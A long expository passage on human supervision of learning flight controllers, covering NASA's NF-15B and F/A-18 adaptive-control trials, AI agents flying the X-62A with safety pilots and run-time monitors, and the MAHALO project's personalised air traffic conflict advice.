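| Its normal (trim) position | A | 5, later 3 | 3 | 4, later 3 | 4, falling to 3 |
| Its normal (trim) position | B | 4 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll | 4 | 2 in pitch, 4 in roll |
| 2 degrees from trim | A | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 degrees from trim | B | 3 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll | 2 | 2 in pitch, 5 in roll |
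| 4 degrees from trim | A | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 degrees from trim | B | 3 | 4 in pitch, 4 in roll | 2 | 2 in pitch, 2 in roll |

NASA's goal was to improve handling by one level. Pilot A's ratings from his first flight with the frozen stabilator, 5 for precise flying and 6 for quick corrections, seemed to leave room for this. A fault in a control channel ended that flight before he could try the learning controller. When he flew the same failure again with learning off, he rated it 3 for both, the same as with learning on. Bomben and colleagues describe the difference between his first ratings and those with learning on as a marked improvement due to the neural network. But his later ratings with learning off suggest that the improvement came from practice.

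Learning did help Pilot A when the stabilator was 2 degrees from trim. The aircraft felt less sluggish to him, and he no longer noticed pitch commands causing roll. Measurements also showed that learning cut the unwanted roll by about 30 per cent near the frequency at which the aircraft naturally pitched.

For Pilot B, learning made the same failure worse. With learning on, he gave roll handling a 7 in two of the three cases. The comparison is imperfect because he gave one rating for both axes with learning off, but he also said that the interference between pitch and roll was worse and "far more noticeable" with the networks on. According to Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, the three frozen positions should have felt almost the same without learning once the first jolt had passed. The different roll ratings suggest that learning made the aircraft handle differently across three similar failures.

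To find out why, they took the weights recorded at the end of each flight and held them constant in a model of the aircraft. One weight in the pitch network had grown large enough to distort the response to roll commands, but setting it to zero brought back unwanted pitching whenever the pilot rolled. In the model, a larger weight in the roll network would have corrected the distortion. That weight hardly changed in flight because the roll errors stayed inside the dead zone even while the aircraft was oscillating. A smaller dead zone might have allowed the correction, but would also have made the system more sensitive to minor errors.

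Results in the gunsight task were also mixed. With the stabilator frozen at trim, Pilot A's rating for quick corrections improved from 5 to 3, but his oscillation rating worsened from 2 to 3. With it frozen 2 degrees from trim, Pilot B's pitch rating for precise tracking worsened from 2.5 with learning off to 6 with learning on. In another run, he found the aircraft hard to judge because his rating kept changing during the task. Bomben and colleagues think the network may have been learning as he flew. A pilot in that position cannot easily tell whether his own flying is improving or the aircraft is changing.

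The canard failure gave the controller a better chance to help, although it was milder in flight than the simulator had predicted. Pilot A's ratings returned to normal in formation and improved in the gunsight task. Pilot B found pitch slightly better but roll worse in the gunsight task. Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* reports later flights with more severe versions of this failure. In one, the strength of the pitch control loop could have fallen by about 44 per cent with learning on before the aircraft became unstable, compared with about 18 per cent with learning off.

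But the weights kept changing when a pilot repeated a test in which he moved the stick back and forth at increasing speed. The aircraft matched the reference model better afterwards, but it had less protection against instability at high frequencies. The learning rule had no measure of how close the aircraft was to instability, so it could respond only after an oscillation began. The pilots had not finished rating the handling when Bosworth wrote, so these flights give better evidence about stability than about how the aircraft felt to fly.

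### How pilot and controller adapt to each other

When an aircraft feels sluggish, the pilot will move the stick further, while a learning controller will strengthen the aircraft's response to the stick. Either adjustment alone might solve the problem, but together they can overcorrect.

Suppose an inch of stick normally pitches the aircraft at 4 degrees per second, and damage halves that to 2. A pilot who wants 4 degrees per second learns to use two inches. Meanwhile the controller restores the normal response, so two inches now produces 8 degrees per second. The pilot reverses the stick, still using the large movements that the weak response required, and overshoots the other way. These abrupt movements create new errors, which change the controller's weights again. The swings can continue while both the pilot and the controller keep changing. If the controller stayed the same, the pilot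 would learn how much stick to use, and if the pilot moved the stick steadily, the weights could settle.

*Adaptive Controller Effects on Pilot Behavior* describes a pilot flying with an adaptive controller as two adaptive controllers interacting, one of them human. Its experiment simulated control-surface failures, partly to find out how the time the controller takes to adapt affects the pilot.

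One example from the NF-15B flights fits this explanation closely. In the gunsight task with the stabilator frozen at trim, Pilot B noticed no significant oscillation with learning off and gave it a 2. With learning on, he gave pitch a 5, but he said the tendency to oscillate disappeared when he used gentler control. The problem therefore seemed to occur only when the controller was learning and the pilot flew forcefully. This is only one pilot's experience of one failure, and the order of the runs may have affected it.

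A pilot's habits may also affect what the controller learns. During the formation task, the pilot unconsciously moved the stick diagonally to cancel the roll that came with each pitch command. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes note that this made pitch and roll motions rise and fall together, which could have affected how the weights changed. Abrupt stick movements always produce brief errors, even in a healthy aircraft, and Bomben and colleagues found that these errors tended to push the weights towards a stronger response, which can cause sustained oscillation.

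The pilots learned to handle the frozen stabilator better than the engineers had expected. Bomben and colleagues concluded that a damage-recovery system might help more by preventing oscillation than by removing all interference between pitch and roll. They also suggested using guest pilots who had not practised on milder failures, because the project pilots could no longer give a true first impression.

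### The F/A-18 trials

After the NF-15B trials, NASA asked researchers for ideas about adaptive control. Based on their replies, it tried simpler controllers, which would be easier to check, and studied harmful interactions between controllers and pilots. Schaefer, Hanson and colleagues noted in *Handling Qualities of Model Reference Adaptive Controllers with Varying Complexity* that the FAA had not yet certified any adaptive controller for commercial aircraft.

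Engineers tested three learning controllers and a conventional one on the F/A-18. The basic learning controller had effectively one adjustable number, or weight, in pitch and one in roll. In the simulator, it sometimes learned too much when the pilot moved the stick rapidly, and the aircraft became unstable. A restrained version slowed learning during large motions and damped the growth of the weights. An extended version added another adjustable number in each axis to cancel outside disturbances.

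Hanson and colleagues report tests with three pilots, two for each failure. One failure reduced the aircraft's natural resistance to pitching by 80 per cent. Another reduced its resistance to rolling by 117 per cent, so a roll tended to build up once it began. Schaefer and colleagues used three pilots for a failure in which moving the stick sideways also made the aircraft pitch, and two for a frozen left stabilator. Neither paper gives the number of flights.

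All three learning controllers improved quick corrections under the reduced-pitch-damping failure but made little difference to precise tracking. Both pilots complained that the aircraft was unpredictable with every learning controller. The controllers were still an improvement for Pilot B, who without learning had to work so hard that he lost too much speed to complete the precise part of the task.

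Pilot A's flight with the restrained controller shows why a good technical score does not guarantee good handling. The aircraft followed the reference model in pitch about as closely as a healthy aircraft did, but he rated its handling 5, worse than the 2 he gave the healthy aircraft. He had been using the rudder and stick in opposite directions, a habit Pilot B did not share. This produced a steady error in roll. The controller changed its roll weight in response, although the aircraft had no fault in roll, and the nose began to trace a figure of eight.

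A more serious case occurred under the reduced-roll-damping failure, when Pilot A was flying behind another aircraft. The restrained controller's roll weight had reached the value needed to cancel the failure. Then the vortex from the lead aircraft's wingtip pushed on his wing and produced a steady error, as in the wake example above. The weight moved to zero, which brought the failure back, and about two seconds later reached the opposite value, which roughly doubled the failure's effect. A severe roll oscillation followed. Pilot A then repeated the task, perhaps more gently, and the published rating comes from this second attempt, so it does not reflect the oscillation.

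The extended controller caused trouble in a healthy aircraft. Pilot A gave it a 5 for quick corrections, but had rated the conventional controller and the other two learning controllers Level 1. Hanson and colleagues found that the number meant to cancel disturbances was oscillating, despite no sign of a disturbance, and was altering the pilot's pitch commands. He had to ease off the controls and let the motion die away.

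The extended controller did best when a fault made sideways stick movements pitch the aircraft. For precise tracking, all three pilots rated the faulty aircraft the same with this controller as a healthy aircraft without learning. They also needed less diagonal stick movement to compensate for the fault. The amount of pitch stick Pilot A used to counter each roll input nearly halved.

### Do pilots prefer simpler controllers?

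The F/A-18 papers do not show that simpler learning suits pilots better in general. Hanson and colleagues began by assuming that "simpler is better", but they meant mainly the cost and safety of building and checking software, and they did not recommend how complex a controller should be.

Some of the results favour the basic version. It had no significant side effects under the pitch and roll damping failures, and it kept the healthy aircraft at Level 1. With the frozen stabilator, Pilot C rated precise tracking one point better with the basic version than with the conventional controller. The improvement disappeared with the restrained version, which he said took more work in pitch. The other pilot rated every controller the same, so the evidence for the basic version with the frozen stabilator is a one-point difference in one pilot's ratings.

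The unwanted-pitching failure gives stronger evidence in the other direction. As features were added to the controller, all three pilots' ratings for precise tracking stayed the same or improved. The basic controller removed about 25 per cent of the unwanted pitching and the extended one about 50 per cent. Schaefer and colleagues tested the controllers in random order, so practice is less likely to explain the trend.

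Predictability seems to matter more to pilots than the number of weights. In each of the troublesome cases, a weight changed in ways the pilot could not predict. The restrained controller's weights, for example, could jump when the stick passed through the centre, where learning sped up again. Adding features gives designers more chances to introduce this problem, but a well-chosen feature can also stop a weight from drifting.

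### Keeping the tests safe

The NF-15B's crew could choose whether the networks adjusted the controls in real time or left them fixed. Pilots could therefore compare the same failure with learning on and off, and each learning period had a definite start. Switching on the full system with a simulated failure took up to 14 switch and button presses. The control room approved each selection beforehand and then checked it against the aircraft's instruments. The pilots had three ways to disengage the system.

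The learning software ran on a single research computer without a backup, so engineers put safety limits in the separate, redundant flight computers. They also capped the size of each neural-network weight. A "floating limiter", an early form of run-time monitor, kept the networks' commands inside a moving window. Small, fast commands passed freely, and the window followed slow changes, such as the steady correction for a jammed control surface. If a command moved too quickly and stayed at the window's edge, or crossed a fixed outer limit, the system disengaged automatically.

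The limiter worked well in normal flying and disengaged the system a few times when pilots flew aggressively. It checked how large the commands were and how fast they changed, but not whether the aircraft still behaved as the pilot expected. A slow change in one of the controller's learned weights could therefore alter the handling without crossing any limit.

The engineers also had to protect the aircraft's structure, because unusual combinations of control-surface positions can overload it. They wanted an onboard safety monitor to calculate the loads, but the calculation needed more memory than the flight computer had. Instead, they planned manoeuvres to stay within 70 per cent of the design limit and watched the loads from the control room. A few aileron loads still reached 84 per cent. On the F/A-18, NASA tested at a single speed and height where no unexpected movement of the control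 surfaces could overload the aircraft and the pilot had room to recover. The pilot started the simulated failure with one press of a button and the learning with another.

Disengaging was safer in these tests than it would be after real damage, because it also removed the simulated failure. A pilot with a real jammed surface would still have the damage after switching off the learning, and might never have flown the aircraft in that state without help. Even in the tests, NASA avoided simulating larger stabilator failures on the NF-15B, partly because the sudden return to normal on disengaging could have jolted the aircraft too much.

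NASA then studied such side effects directly. Hanson, Schaefer and Burken proposed a scale for rating the nuisance that a learning controller causes, along with measures of how aggressively a pilot is flying. *Adaptive Augmenting Control Flight Characterization Experiment on an F/A-18* describes tests of the Space Launch System rocket's adaptive controller, which adjusts the overall strength of the rocket's steering. In *Launch Vehicle Manual Steering with Adaptive Augmenting Control* (2015), Hanson, Miller and colleagues used a piloted aircraft to look for harmful interactions between that controller and a person steering by hand.

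## The X-62A test aircraft and its safety pilots

Unlike NASA's learning controllers, which adjusted themselves while a pilot was flying, the AI agents that have flown the US Air Force's X-62A since December 2022 learned on the ground, and engineers changed the software between flights. An agent here is a program that chooses and flies manoeuvres by itself. Developers often train agents by reinforcement learning, in which the program tries actions over thousands or millions of simulated encounters and a scoring rule rewards the ones that work. In the FAA's terms, the X-62A's pilots supervised learned AI, but the version could change from one flight to the next.

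The X-62A is a one-off, two-seat F-16 that the Air Force Test Pilot School flies from Edwards Air Force Base in California. It is also called VISTA, short for Variable In-flight Simulator Test Aircraft, because its computers can make it handle like a different aircraft. The computers can also put an experimental program in control. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) explains that experiments stay within a smaller range of speeds, angles and loads than the aircraft can withstand, which leaves a safety pilot room to recover.

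### From the simulator to close-range combat

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran the first combat trials under its Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme. DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports that developers loaded their AI agents into the X-62A in early December 2022, after less than three years of work that began with simulated F-16s. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) says a joint team flew 12 tests with AI agents between 1 and 16 December. DefenseScoop (2024) reports a total of 21 ACE flights by September 2023, when the X-62A first flew against a crewed F-16.

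In *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, Kohler (2024) reports for the Air Force that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across those 21 flights. That averages nearly 4,800 lines per flight, so a safety pilot had little reason to assume that an agent would fly as it had the time before. The line count is a poor measure of how much the flying changed, though, because a thousand edited lines may make no difference that a pilot can feel, and retraining a neural network can alter every manoeuvre without anyone editing the code.

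The pilots worked up from defensive manoeuvres to offensive ones and then to nose-to-nose passes, in which the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they would cover 2,000 feet in little more than a second. A safety pilot can't wait until then to see whether the agent will turn away, and has to step in at an agreed distance well before. The agent's compliance with such rules therefore mattered more than its skill in combat. An earlier agent had beaten a human pilot in all five of its simulated fights, but its developers had not yet trained it to follow the rules that keep pilots safe, according to The Washington Times (2024). Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who ran ACE, told reporters that the first live dogfights mainly tested whether the AI could fly safely (Overt Defense, *First US Air Force AI Dogfights Focused On Safety,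 Confidence Building*, 2024). Neither DARPA nor the Air Force laboratory said who won.

The safety pilots could disengage the agent without relying on it, and Kohler writes that they never had to during the dogfights. This is encouraging, but the claim comes from the organisation that ran the tests and covers only the dogfights, not the rest of the 21 flights. Kohler doesn't say how many engagements there were or how often an automatic limit ended a test before a pilot needed to act.

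He also calls the programme the first use of machine learning in flight-critical systems. NASA's NF-15B had flown with neural networks in 2006, but those networks had far less control than the X-62A's agents, which set the aircraft's flight path.

### Newer agents and live sensors

More recent tests have added new tasks and new suppliers. In February 2026 Lockheed Martin announced that students at the Test Pilot School had flown missile-evading agents through more than 100 test points (short, planned parts of a flight test). The Aviationist (2026) could not establish whether the company had alternated between training and flying the agents or had completed the training before the flights. The difference matters for the students because they would have flown a series of agents in the first case and perhaps only one in the second.

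Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* describes two programmes that the school flew in April 2026. In one, HAVE HEAT, an agent steered the X-62A towards another aircraft using live data from an infrared sensor. It made 27 intercepts of a T-38 jet in eight flights, according to Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026). Earlier tests had typically used simulated sensor data, and New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors* notes that real data are noisier and less complete. A frozen agent may therefore fly differently because its sensor has produced something unusual, not only because engineers have replaced it, and the two causes can look alike to the safety pilot.

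The other programme, HAVE HOLIDAYS, put an outside supplier's agent on the aircraft and tested stricter safety rules, which prevent an autonomous aircraft from breaking limits its users set. The Air Force has not said how often those rules took effect.

Lockheed Martin says that a tool called "Supermassive" sped up the production of agents, and that integrating and ground-testing the HAVE HEAT agents took three months. If developers produce agents faster, pilots may get less time with each one. DARPA also reports AI-controlled flights of standard F-16s, which engineers modified under a programme called VENOM without changing the jets' core software. The Air Force still requires a human safety pilot on every X-62A flight.

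### What the safety pilot does

Hobbs and colleagues describe the safety pilot's job in a hypothetical test called Have Leash, in which a neural network would fly the X-62A or a converted Learjet into formation behind a crewed aircraft. The safety pilot flies the aircraft to the test range and between test points. A second crew member, the test engineer, switches the neural network on for each test point and off at the end. While it is on, the safety pilot keeps the lead aircraft in sight, watches for unsafe behaviour and stays ready to take over. People in a control room on the ground choose the test points and can also end a test.

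Two automatic systems help the safety pilot. One corrects the network's commands if they would take the aircraft too close to its leader or out of the permitted airspace. The other monitors the aircraft's condition, including its speed, angle to the airflow and loads. When one of these passes a limit, a "safety trip" shuts off the whole experiment, restores the normal handling of the F-16 or Learjet and gives the safety pilot control. The pilot also backs up the system that prevents collisions and keeps the aircraft on the range.

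### How a run-time monitor works

Both of these systems are run-time monitors. Designers cannot verify everything a complex controller might do, so they put a simpler function, the monitor, between the controller and the aircraft. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) stresses the separation between the two, which lets engineers design the main controller for performance and the monitor for safety.

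The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the Air Force added to its F-16 fleet in 2014, works this way without any machine learning, and the complex controller it limits is the human pilot. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (Hobbs and Li, 2023) reports that the system had by then been credited with saving 13 pilots in 12 aircraft.

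In normal flight, Auto GCAS does not change the pilot's commands and compares the aircraft's predicted path with the terrain. Its backup controller has one manoeuvre, rolling the wings level and pulling up at five times the force of gravity (5g). The safety boundary is the last point from which that manoeuvre would clear the ground.

Suppose, using invented figures, that an F-16 is diving at 500 feet per second, would lose another 2,000 feet before the manoeuvre levelled it off, and has a safety margin of 100 feet. The boundary is then 2,100 feet above the ground, and a pilot at 6,000 feet has 7.8 seconds before reaching it. If he begins to pull out at 3,000 feet, the dive becomes shallower, the height he needs shrinks, and the system never acts. If he has lost consciousness, the system takes control at 2,100 feet, flies the pull-up and returns the controls once the aircraft is clear of the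 terrain.

Auto GCAS deliberately switches in late, and Hobbs and Li write that it acts only after a human pilot would have acted. Its designers ranked their requirements as "do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions", so preventing collisions, the system's purpose, came last. An earlier pull-up would leave more height to spare, but it would interrupt pilots who were flying low on purpose, and they might switch the system off.

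The safety trips on the X-62A reverse these roles. The machine is the complex controller and the safety pilot is the backup, so the arrangement works only if the pilot is ready when a trip occurs. After a trip, someone has to reactivate the agent before it can control the aircraft again.

### Sharing control near the boundary

Auto GCAS and the safety trips transfer control all at once. A monitor can also take over by degrees, and engineers tested one of this kind, called Guardrails, on the X-62A in September 2024. In the tests it supervised a human pilot, not an AI agent. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, explain that its backup manoeuvre is a level turn through 180 degrees. Many times a second, it uses a simplified model of the aircraft to predict what would happen if that turn began now. The smallest margin on the predicted path, h, measures how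 safe the aircraft is. The monitor then mixes the pilot's command with the backup's:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command, where λ = e^(−βh)

The designers choose β, a positive number that sets how close the aircraft gets to the boundary before the monitor begins to have a noticeable effect. At the boundary, h is zero and λ is 1, so the backup has full control. Far from the boundary, λ is almost zero and the pilot flies normally.

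Suppose β is 0.5, h is a margin in seconds, and a pilot rolls towards forbidden airspace at 20 degrees per second while the backup would roll away at 10. With six seconds of margin, λ is 0.05 and the aircraft rolls towards the boundary at 18.5 degrees per second. With one second left, λ is 0.61 and the roll towards the boundary slows to 1.8 degrees per second. With no margin left, the aircraft rolls away at 10 degrees per second. When the pilot turns away from the boundary, the margin grows and control returns to the pilot without anyone pressing a button.

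The pilot flew 14 test points over five flights and tried to break the limits. In one test, Guardrails held the aircraft between 18,700 and 22,700 feet. In another, the pilot rolled hard towards a forbidden area for about 25 seconds, but the aircraft kept flying alongside it. Singletary and colleagues report complete success, although the measured g-forces exceeded their limits by fractions of a g. Guardrails had limited the command, but the real aircraft slightly overshot it, which the simplified model did not predict.

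The tests also exposed a conflict between safety and the pilot's authority. When the pilot kept pushing down at the altitude floor, the aircraft bobbed gently as control shifted between the pilot and the backup. A stronger backup would have reduced the bobbing, but the engineers wanted the pilot to keep some control near the limit. Guardrails also activated further from the floor than necessary.

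There is less evidence about the same approach with a learned agent. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) applied a related monitor to a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, but only in a simulation of the X-62A.

### A fixed limit around changing behaviour

A monitor helps someone supervising a changing system mainly because its boundary can stay fixed when the system's behaviour changes. One version of an agent might turn back two miles from the edge of the test range, and the next might fly right up to it. What the pilot learned from watching the earlier version would then be out of date, but the pilot could still rely on the edge and the backup manoeuvre being the same.

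A monitor can also help people detect a change in the agent's behavior. If it intervened in 1 of 50 runs with the old version and 10 of 50 with the new one, the new version is flying closer to its limits, even if every run ended safely. Hobbs and colleagues' design records when the monitor is active, so engineers could make this comparison after each update. But a change that keeps the agent away from those limits, such as a habit of turning later or more sharply, would not show up in the count.

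The boundary can change during a flight, because in the same design the crew can switch off the collision and airspace monitor, adjust its settings or enter new airspace limits. Without safeguards, a crew could misunderstand the monitor as well as the agent. Hobbs and colleagues want the safety pilot to be flying when the limits change, and want the system to check that the aircraft is far enough from the new boundary to avoid crossing it.

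A monitor can protect only against the hazards its designers included. In some of the Guardrails tests, the aircraft lost speed rapidly. The monitor did not control airspeed, and its simplified model had no equation for how airspeed changes, so the aircraft could slow down while staying above the floor and inside the permitted area. Singletary and colleagues suggest adding limits on pitch and on the angle to the airflow.

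Hobbs and colleagues tried to find such gaps before any flight. They took the signals that pass between people, computers and aircraft and asked what would happen if each was missing, wrong, early, late or of the wrong duration. They also listed conditions that are desirable but hard to enforce strictly. For example, the wingman should stay out of the leader's jet wash because lingering there can cause a loss of control, but crossing it quickly may do no harm. They leave these conditions to the safety pilot rather than the monitor, and require that someone tell the pilot so. They also list distraction of the pilot by the agent's behaviour as a possible cause of an accident. An analysis like this covers only what its authors understand about the system, and a new version may do things they had no reason to consider.

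A monitor can also intervene when it shouldn't. *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) uses "nuisance" for interventions that are unnecessary, badly timed or disruptive. These affect safety indirectly, by reducing pilots' trust in the system. Hobbs and Li cite a study in which a pilot thought that a single mistake by an automatic ground-collision system would probably lead pilots to turn it off. Updating the agent can cause nuisance interventions even when the monitor stays the same, if the new version makes safe but abrupt approaches to the boundary that the old one never made.

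Pilots may also not understand why a system has intervened. Auto GCAS rolls the wings level and then pulls up hard, which is easy to recognise, and Hobbs and Li count this among the reasons for its success. Blended control is harder to recognise because the aircraft only partly follows the pilot's stick inputs. The Guardrails pilot knew the purpose of the test, but a pilot who did not might suspect a fault in the controls. Michael Adams similarly had no sign that the X-15's control system was causing the final oscillation. The display in the Have Leash design shows whether the monitor is active, intervening, off or faulty. The pilot would know from it that the monitor had intervened, but not which limit had triggered the intervention.

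### From test pilots to airline crews

The X-62A flights show that trained people can supervise agents that change often, under conditions that few airline crews have. Have Leash was planned for daylight and clear weather, over a test range, with a script that the team had already run in simulation. If other traffic came close, the safety pilot would take over until it had gone. The crew could abandon a test point whenever they were unsure and fly the aircraft home as an ordinary F-16. An airline crew may see the system behave strangely at night, in cloud, among other aircraft and while talking to a controller, and they would have to continue the flight after switching it off.

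Airliners also have less room for a late recovery. Designers must typically allow for loads of 2.5g, half the 5g that Auto GCAS uses. Level flight takes up 1g, which leaves 1.5g to bend the flight path upwards, compared with 4g for Auto GCAS. At the same speed and dive angle, the gentler pull-up needs roughly 2.7 times the height. A monitor for an airliner would therefore have to act earlier, when a competent crew might still be about to correct the problem themselves, so nuisance interventions would be harder to avoid.

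Airlines could use some of the same preparation. An airline can tell its crews which version of the system they have and let them try it in a simulator first. Its engineers can keep the monitor separate from the system that changes and give pilots a way to disengage that doesn't depend on that system.

A test pilot's attention is much harder to transfer to airline flying. The test pilot expects the agent to do something wrong and watches it for short periods with no other job. Hobbs and Li observe that people usually assume at first that automation is perfect. They also describe a test in which the human supervisor did not stay alert. An experimental self-driving car with a safety driver at the wheel caused a death, the first such death to be investigated, and the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that complacency about the automation was a major factor. A long airline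 flight is more like hours of uneventful driving than like a dogfight.

Crews also need to know that an automatic function exists and what it can do. Before the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, an automatic function repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. The function followed fixed rules and had never learned anything. Hobbs and Li, citing the NTSB, list poor crew training and withholding information from crews among the main failures.

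## Conflict advice fitted to the individual controller in the MAHALO project

Air traffic controllers often have several safe solutions to the same problem, and two experienced controllers may choose differently. Researchers on MAHALO, an EU-funded project that ended in November 2022, asked whether an advisory tool should suggest the solution the individual controller would have chosen, and how much of its reasoning the tool should show.

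The tool dealt with conflicts, in which two aircraft are on course to lose the minimum separation, typically 5 nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically in high-altitude airspace. The aircraft may be meeting head-on, converging, or overtaking one another. *Diffusion-RL Based Air Traffic Conflict Detection and Resolution Method* (2025) lists the usual remedies, which are to turn an aircraft, change its speed or assign it a different level. The controller also has to choose which aircraft to move, how early to act and how much room to leave. If she aims for 9 miles instead of 6, the aircraft flies further, but she has more time to react if something goes wrong.

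Two earlier experiments had made personal advice look promising, according to *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution* by Westin, Borst and colleagues. In the first, researchers on the MUFASA project showed 16 controllers disguised replays of their own past solutions. The controllers accepted these more often than other advice and responded to them faster. But a replay works only for a conflict that the controller has already solved. In the second experiment, researchers therefore trained a separate neural network for each of 12 novices to predict what that person would do. These networks predicted better than networks trained on everyone's data together, and did best for people who solved similar conflicts in similar ways.

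### Training on controllers' own solutions

MAHALO ran trials in Italy in December 2021 and January 2022, then in Sweden in March and April 2022. *Transparent and Personalised AI Support in Air Traffic Control*, by Bonelli, Borst and colleagues, reports 20 participants in Italy and 16 in Sweden. Westin and colleagues report 34 in total, two of whom they excluded because of erroneous data, leaving 18 controllers in Italy and 14 in Sweden. The Italian group averaged 21 years' experience and the Swedish group more than 16.

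Each controller first solved 36 conflicts without advice. The researchers used six traffic situations, each repeated six times, and could rotate the map so that the controllers would not recognise the repeats. Each run took two and a half minutes at double speed and had up to 22 aircraft in the sector. Two of the aircraft were at the same altitude and would have collided if nobody had acted.

The neural network learned from small images of these conflicts. Each image showed a "solution space diagram", which marks the headings and speeds that would bring an aircraft into conflict with another. The researchers labelled each image with the controller's solution, grouped by bands of heading change. For example, if she turned aircraft A 13 degrees to the right, they labelled the image "aircraft A, 11 to 15 degrees". After enough examples, the network could predict the band for a new image.

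There were too few examples to train a reliable network for each controller, so Westin and colleagues built the personal models themselves by looking for consistent patterns in how each controller had solved the repeated conflicts. They had only six solutions per conflict to work from, and most controllers had varied which aircraft they turned, in which direction, and how far apart they kept the pair. Bonelli and colleagues, writing before the Swedish trials finished, instead describe the personal advice as an exact replay of the controller's earlier solution.

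A network for the whole group did work. The Italian version learned from 720 solutions. The Swedish version learned from 1,296, including those 720, so more than half of the examples behind the Swedish group advice came from Italian controllers.

All of this learning took place before the main trials, which followed four to six weeks after the first session. The models were then frozen, so changing or refusing a suggestion did not affect the next one. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, the project report on the European Commission's research website, describes MAHALO as a system that "learns from the individual operator", but this applies only to its preparation. The trials can therefore show how controllers respond to advice that resembles their own work, but not how they cope when the advice keeps changing.

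### The advice and explanations compared

In the main trials, an automated agent handled the routine work, such as accepting aircraft into the sector and handing them over to the next one. It also detected conflicts and suggested a turn for one of the two aircraft. The controller could accept the turn, adjust the heading by a few degrees, turn the aircraft the other way or change its altitude. Swedish controllers could also reject the suggestion and move the other aircraft.

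Each suggestion came from the controller's personal model, the group model or an "optimal" model that used no data from controllers. The researchers built the optimal model by using reinforcement learning to tune an existing conflict-solving algorithm. Training adjusted the algorithm's target separation and how far ahead it acted, using a scoring rule that favoured keeping aircraft apart with short detours.

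The researchers gave this program different options in the two countries, and its solutions differed greatly. In Italy, it targeted 6.6 miles of separation in one conflict and 7.7 in the other, with a gentle turn about 20 seconds into the run. In Sweden, it targeted more than 10 miles in both conflicts and acted no earlier than 96 seconds into the run. The aircraft were in the same positions in both countries, so "optimal" here means best under the designers' goals and the options they allowed, not best in every expert's view.

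The display had three levels of explanation. The lowest showed only a line for the suggested heading, the middle added the solution space diagram, and the highest also added a short text giving the tool's target separation. Three kinds of advice and three levels of explanation made nine combinations, and every controller handled two conflicts under each. In one, the aircraft's paths crossed at 68 degrees, and in the other at 134 degrees, which is closer to head-on.

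The researchers recorded whether the controller accepted or altered the suggestion, how long she took, and by how many miles she changed its target separation. After each suggestion, she rated how much she agreed with it, how closely it matched what she would have done, and how well she understood it. She rated her workload at the end of the run. None of these seven items is a measure of the final solution's quality.

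### Mixed results for personal advice

The table shows the two measures that differed most clearly between the kinds of advice in Westin and colleagues' results. A smaller change in separation means that the controller altered the tool's advice less.

| Trial and crossing angle | Agreement with the advice | Average change to the advised separation |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, 68° | Optimal rated above personal and group | Optimal 0.54 miles, group 1.52, personal 1.62 |
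| Italy, 134° | No overall difference | No significant difference |
| Sweden, 68° | Personal and optimal rated above group | Personal 0.70 miles, group 1.45, optimal 2.02 |
| Sweden, 134° | Personal and group rated above optimal | Largest for optimal |

Acceptance followed a similar pattern. In the Italian 68-degree conflict, controllers generally took optimal advice as given and made small changes to the other types. In both Swedish conflicts, they generally took personal advice as given and often altered optimal advice. Response times differed in only one of the four cases, the Swedish 68-degree conflict, where controllers responded faster to personal advice than to group advice.

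Westin and colleagues conclude that personalisation makes an advisory system more acceptable and easier to work with. The Swedish results support this conclusion, but the Italian results do not. In the Italian 68-degree conflict, when the display showed only the heading line, controllers rated optimal advice as closer to their own solution than the advice designed to copy it. The personal models may have missed what these controllers wanted, or the controllers may have recognised an early, gentle turn as the one they would like to have made. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations because the types of advice differed in timing, angle and separation.

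The evidence on workload is weaker still. Ratings differed significantly between the kinds of advice in only one of four cases, the Italian 134-degree conflict (p = 0.044). In that case, workload rose as the advice became less personal, but the largest difference, between personal and optimal advice, was not significant when tested alone. If advice had no effect on workload, four independent tests at the 5 per cent threshold would produce at least one positive result about 19 per cent of the time. The SESAR Joint Undertaking, the European air traffic research partnership that sponsored MAHALO, nevertheless lists "reduction in perceived workload" as a benefit of the project.

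A further analysis gives better evidence that fit matters. The researchers looked only at the optimal advice, which was the same for everyone in a given trial, and compared controllers whose usual separation was close to the advice's target with those whose usual separation was further from it. In the Italian 134-degree conflict, at the highest level of explanation, controllers in the closer group changed the separation by a median of 0 miles, and those in the other group by 2.57 miles. The Swedish medians for the same angle and level of explanation were 1.05 and 3.24 miles.

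These groups had only seven or nine controllers each, and the researchers thought of the split after noticing a pattern in the first session's data. Most of the comparisons were not significant, and in one Italian case the controllers further from the target agreed more with the advice. A controller who likes 10 miles of separation would also be expected to change advice that aims for 7. Still, the analysis identifies a particular preference that a tool could match. In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Air Traffic Management*, Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023) recommend target separation as suitable for personalisation.

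### More explanation did not bring more agreement

The researchers found no main effect of explanation on any measure. They had expected controllers to respond better to advice that came with more explanation, but the trend ran slightly the other way. In the Italian 134-degree conflict, agreement with group advice rose as the display showed more explanation, while agreement with personal and optimal advice fell.

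Westin and colleagues think this happened because the explanation revealed how much separation the tool was aiming for. A controller could then compare that target with her own preference, and if the two were far apart, she had a clear reason to alter the heading. On this view, explanation should help people judge whether the advice suits the situation and refuse it when it doesn't.

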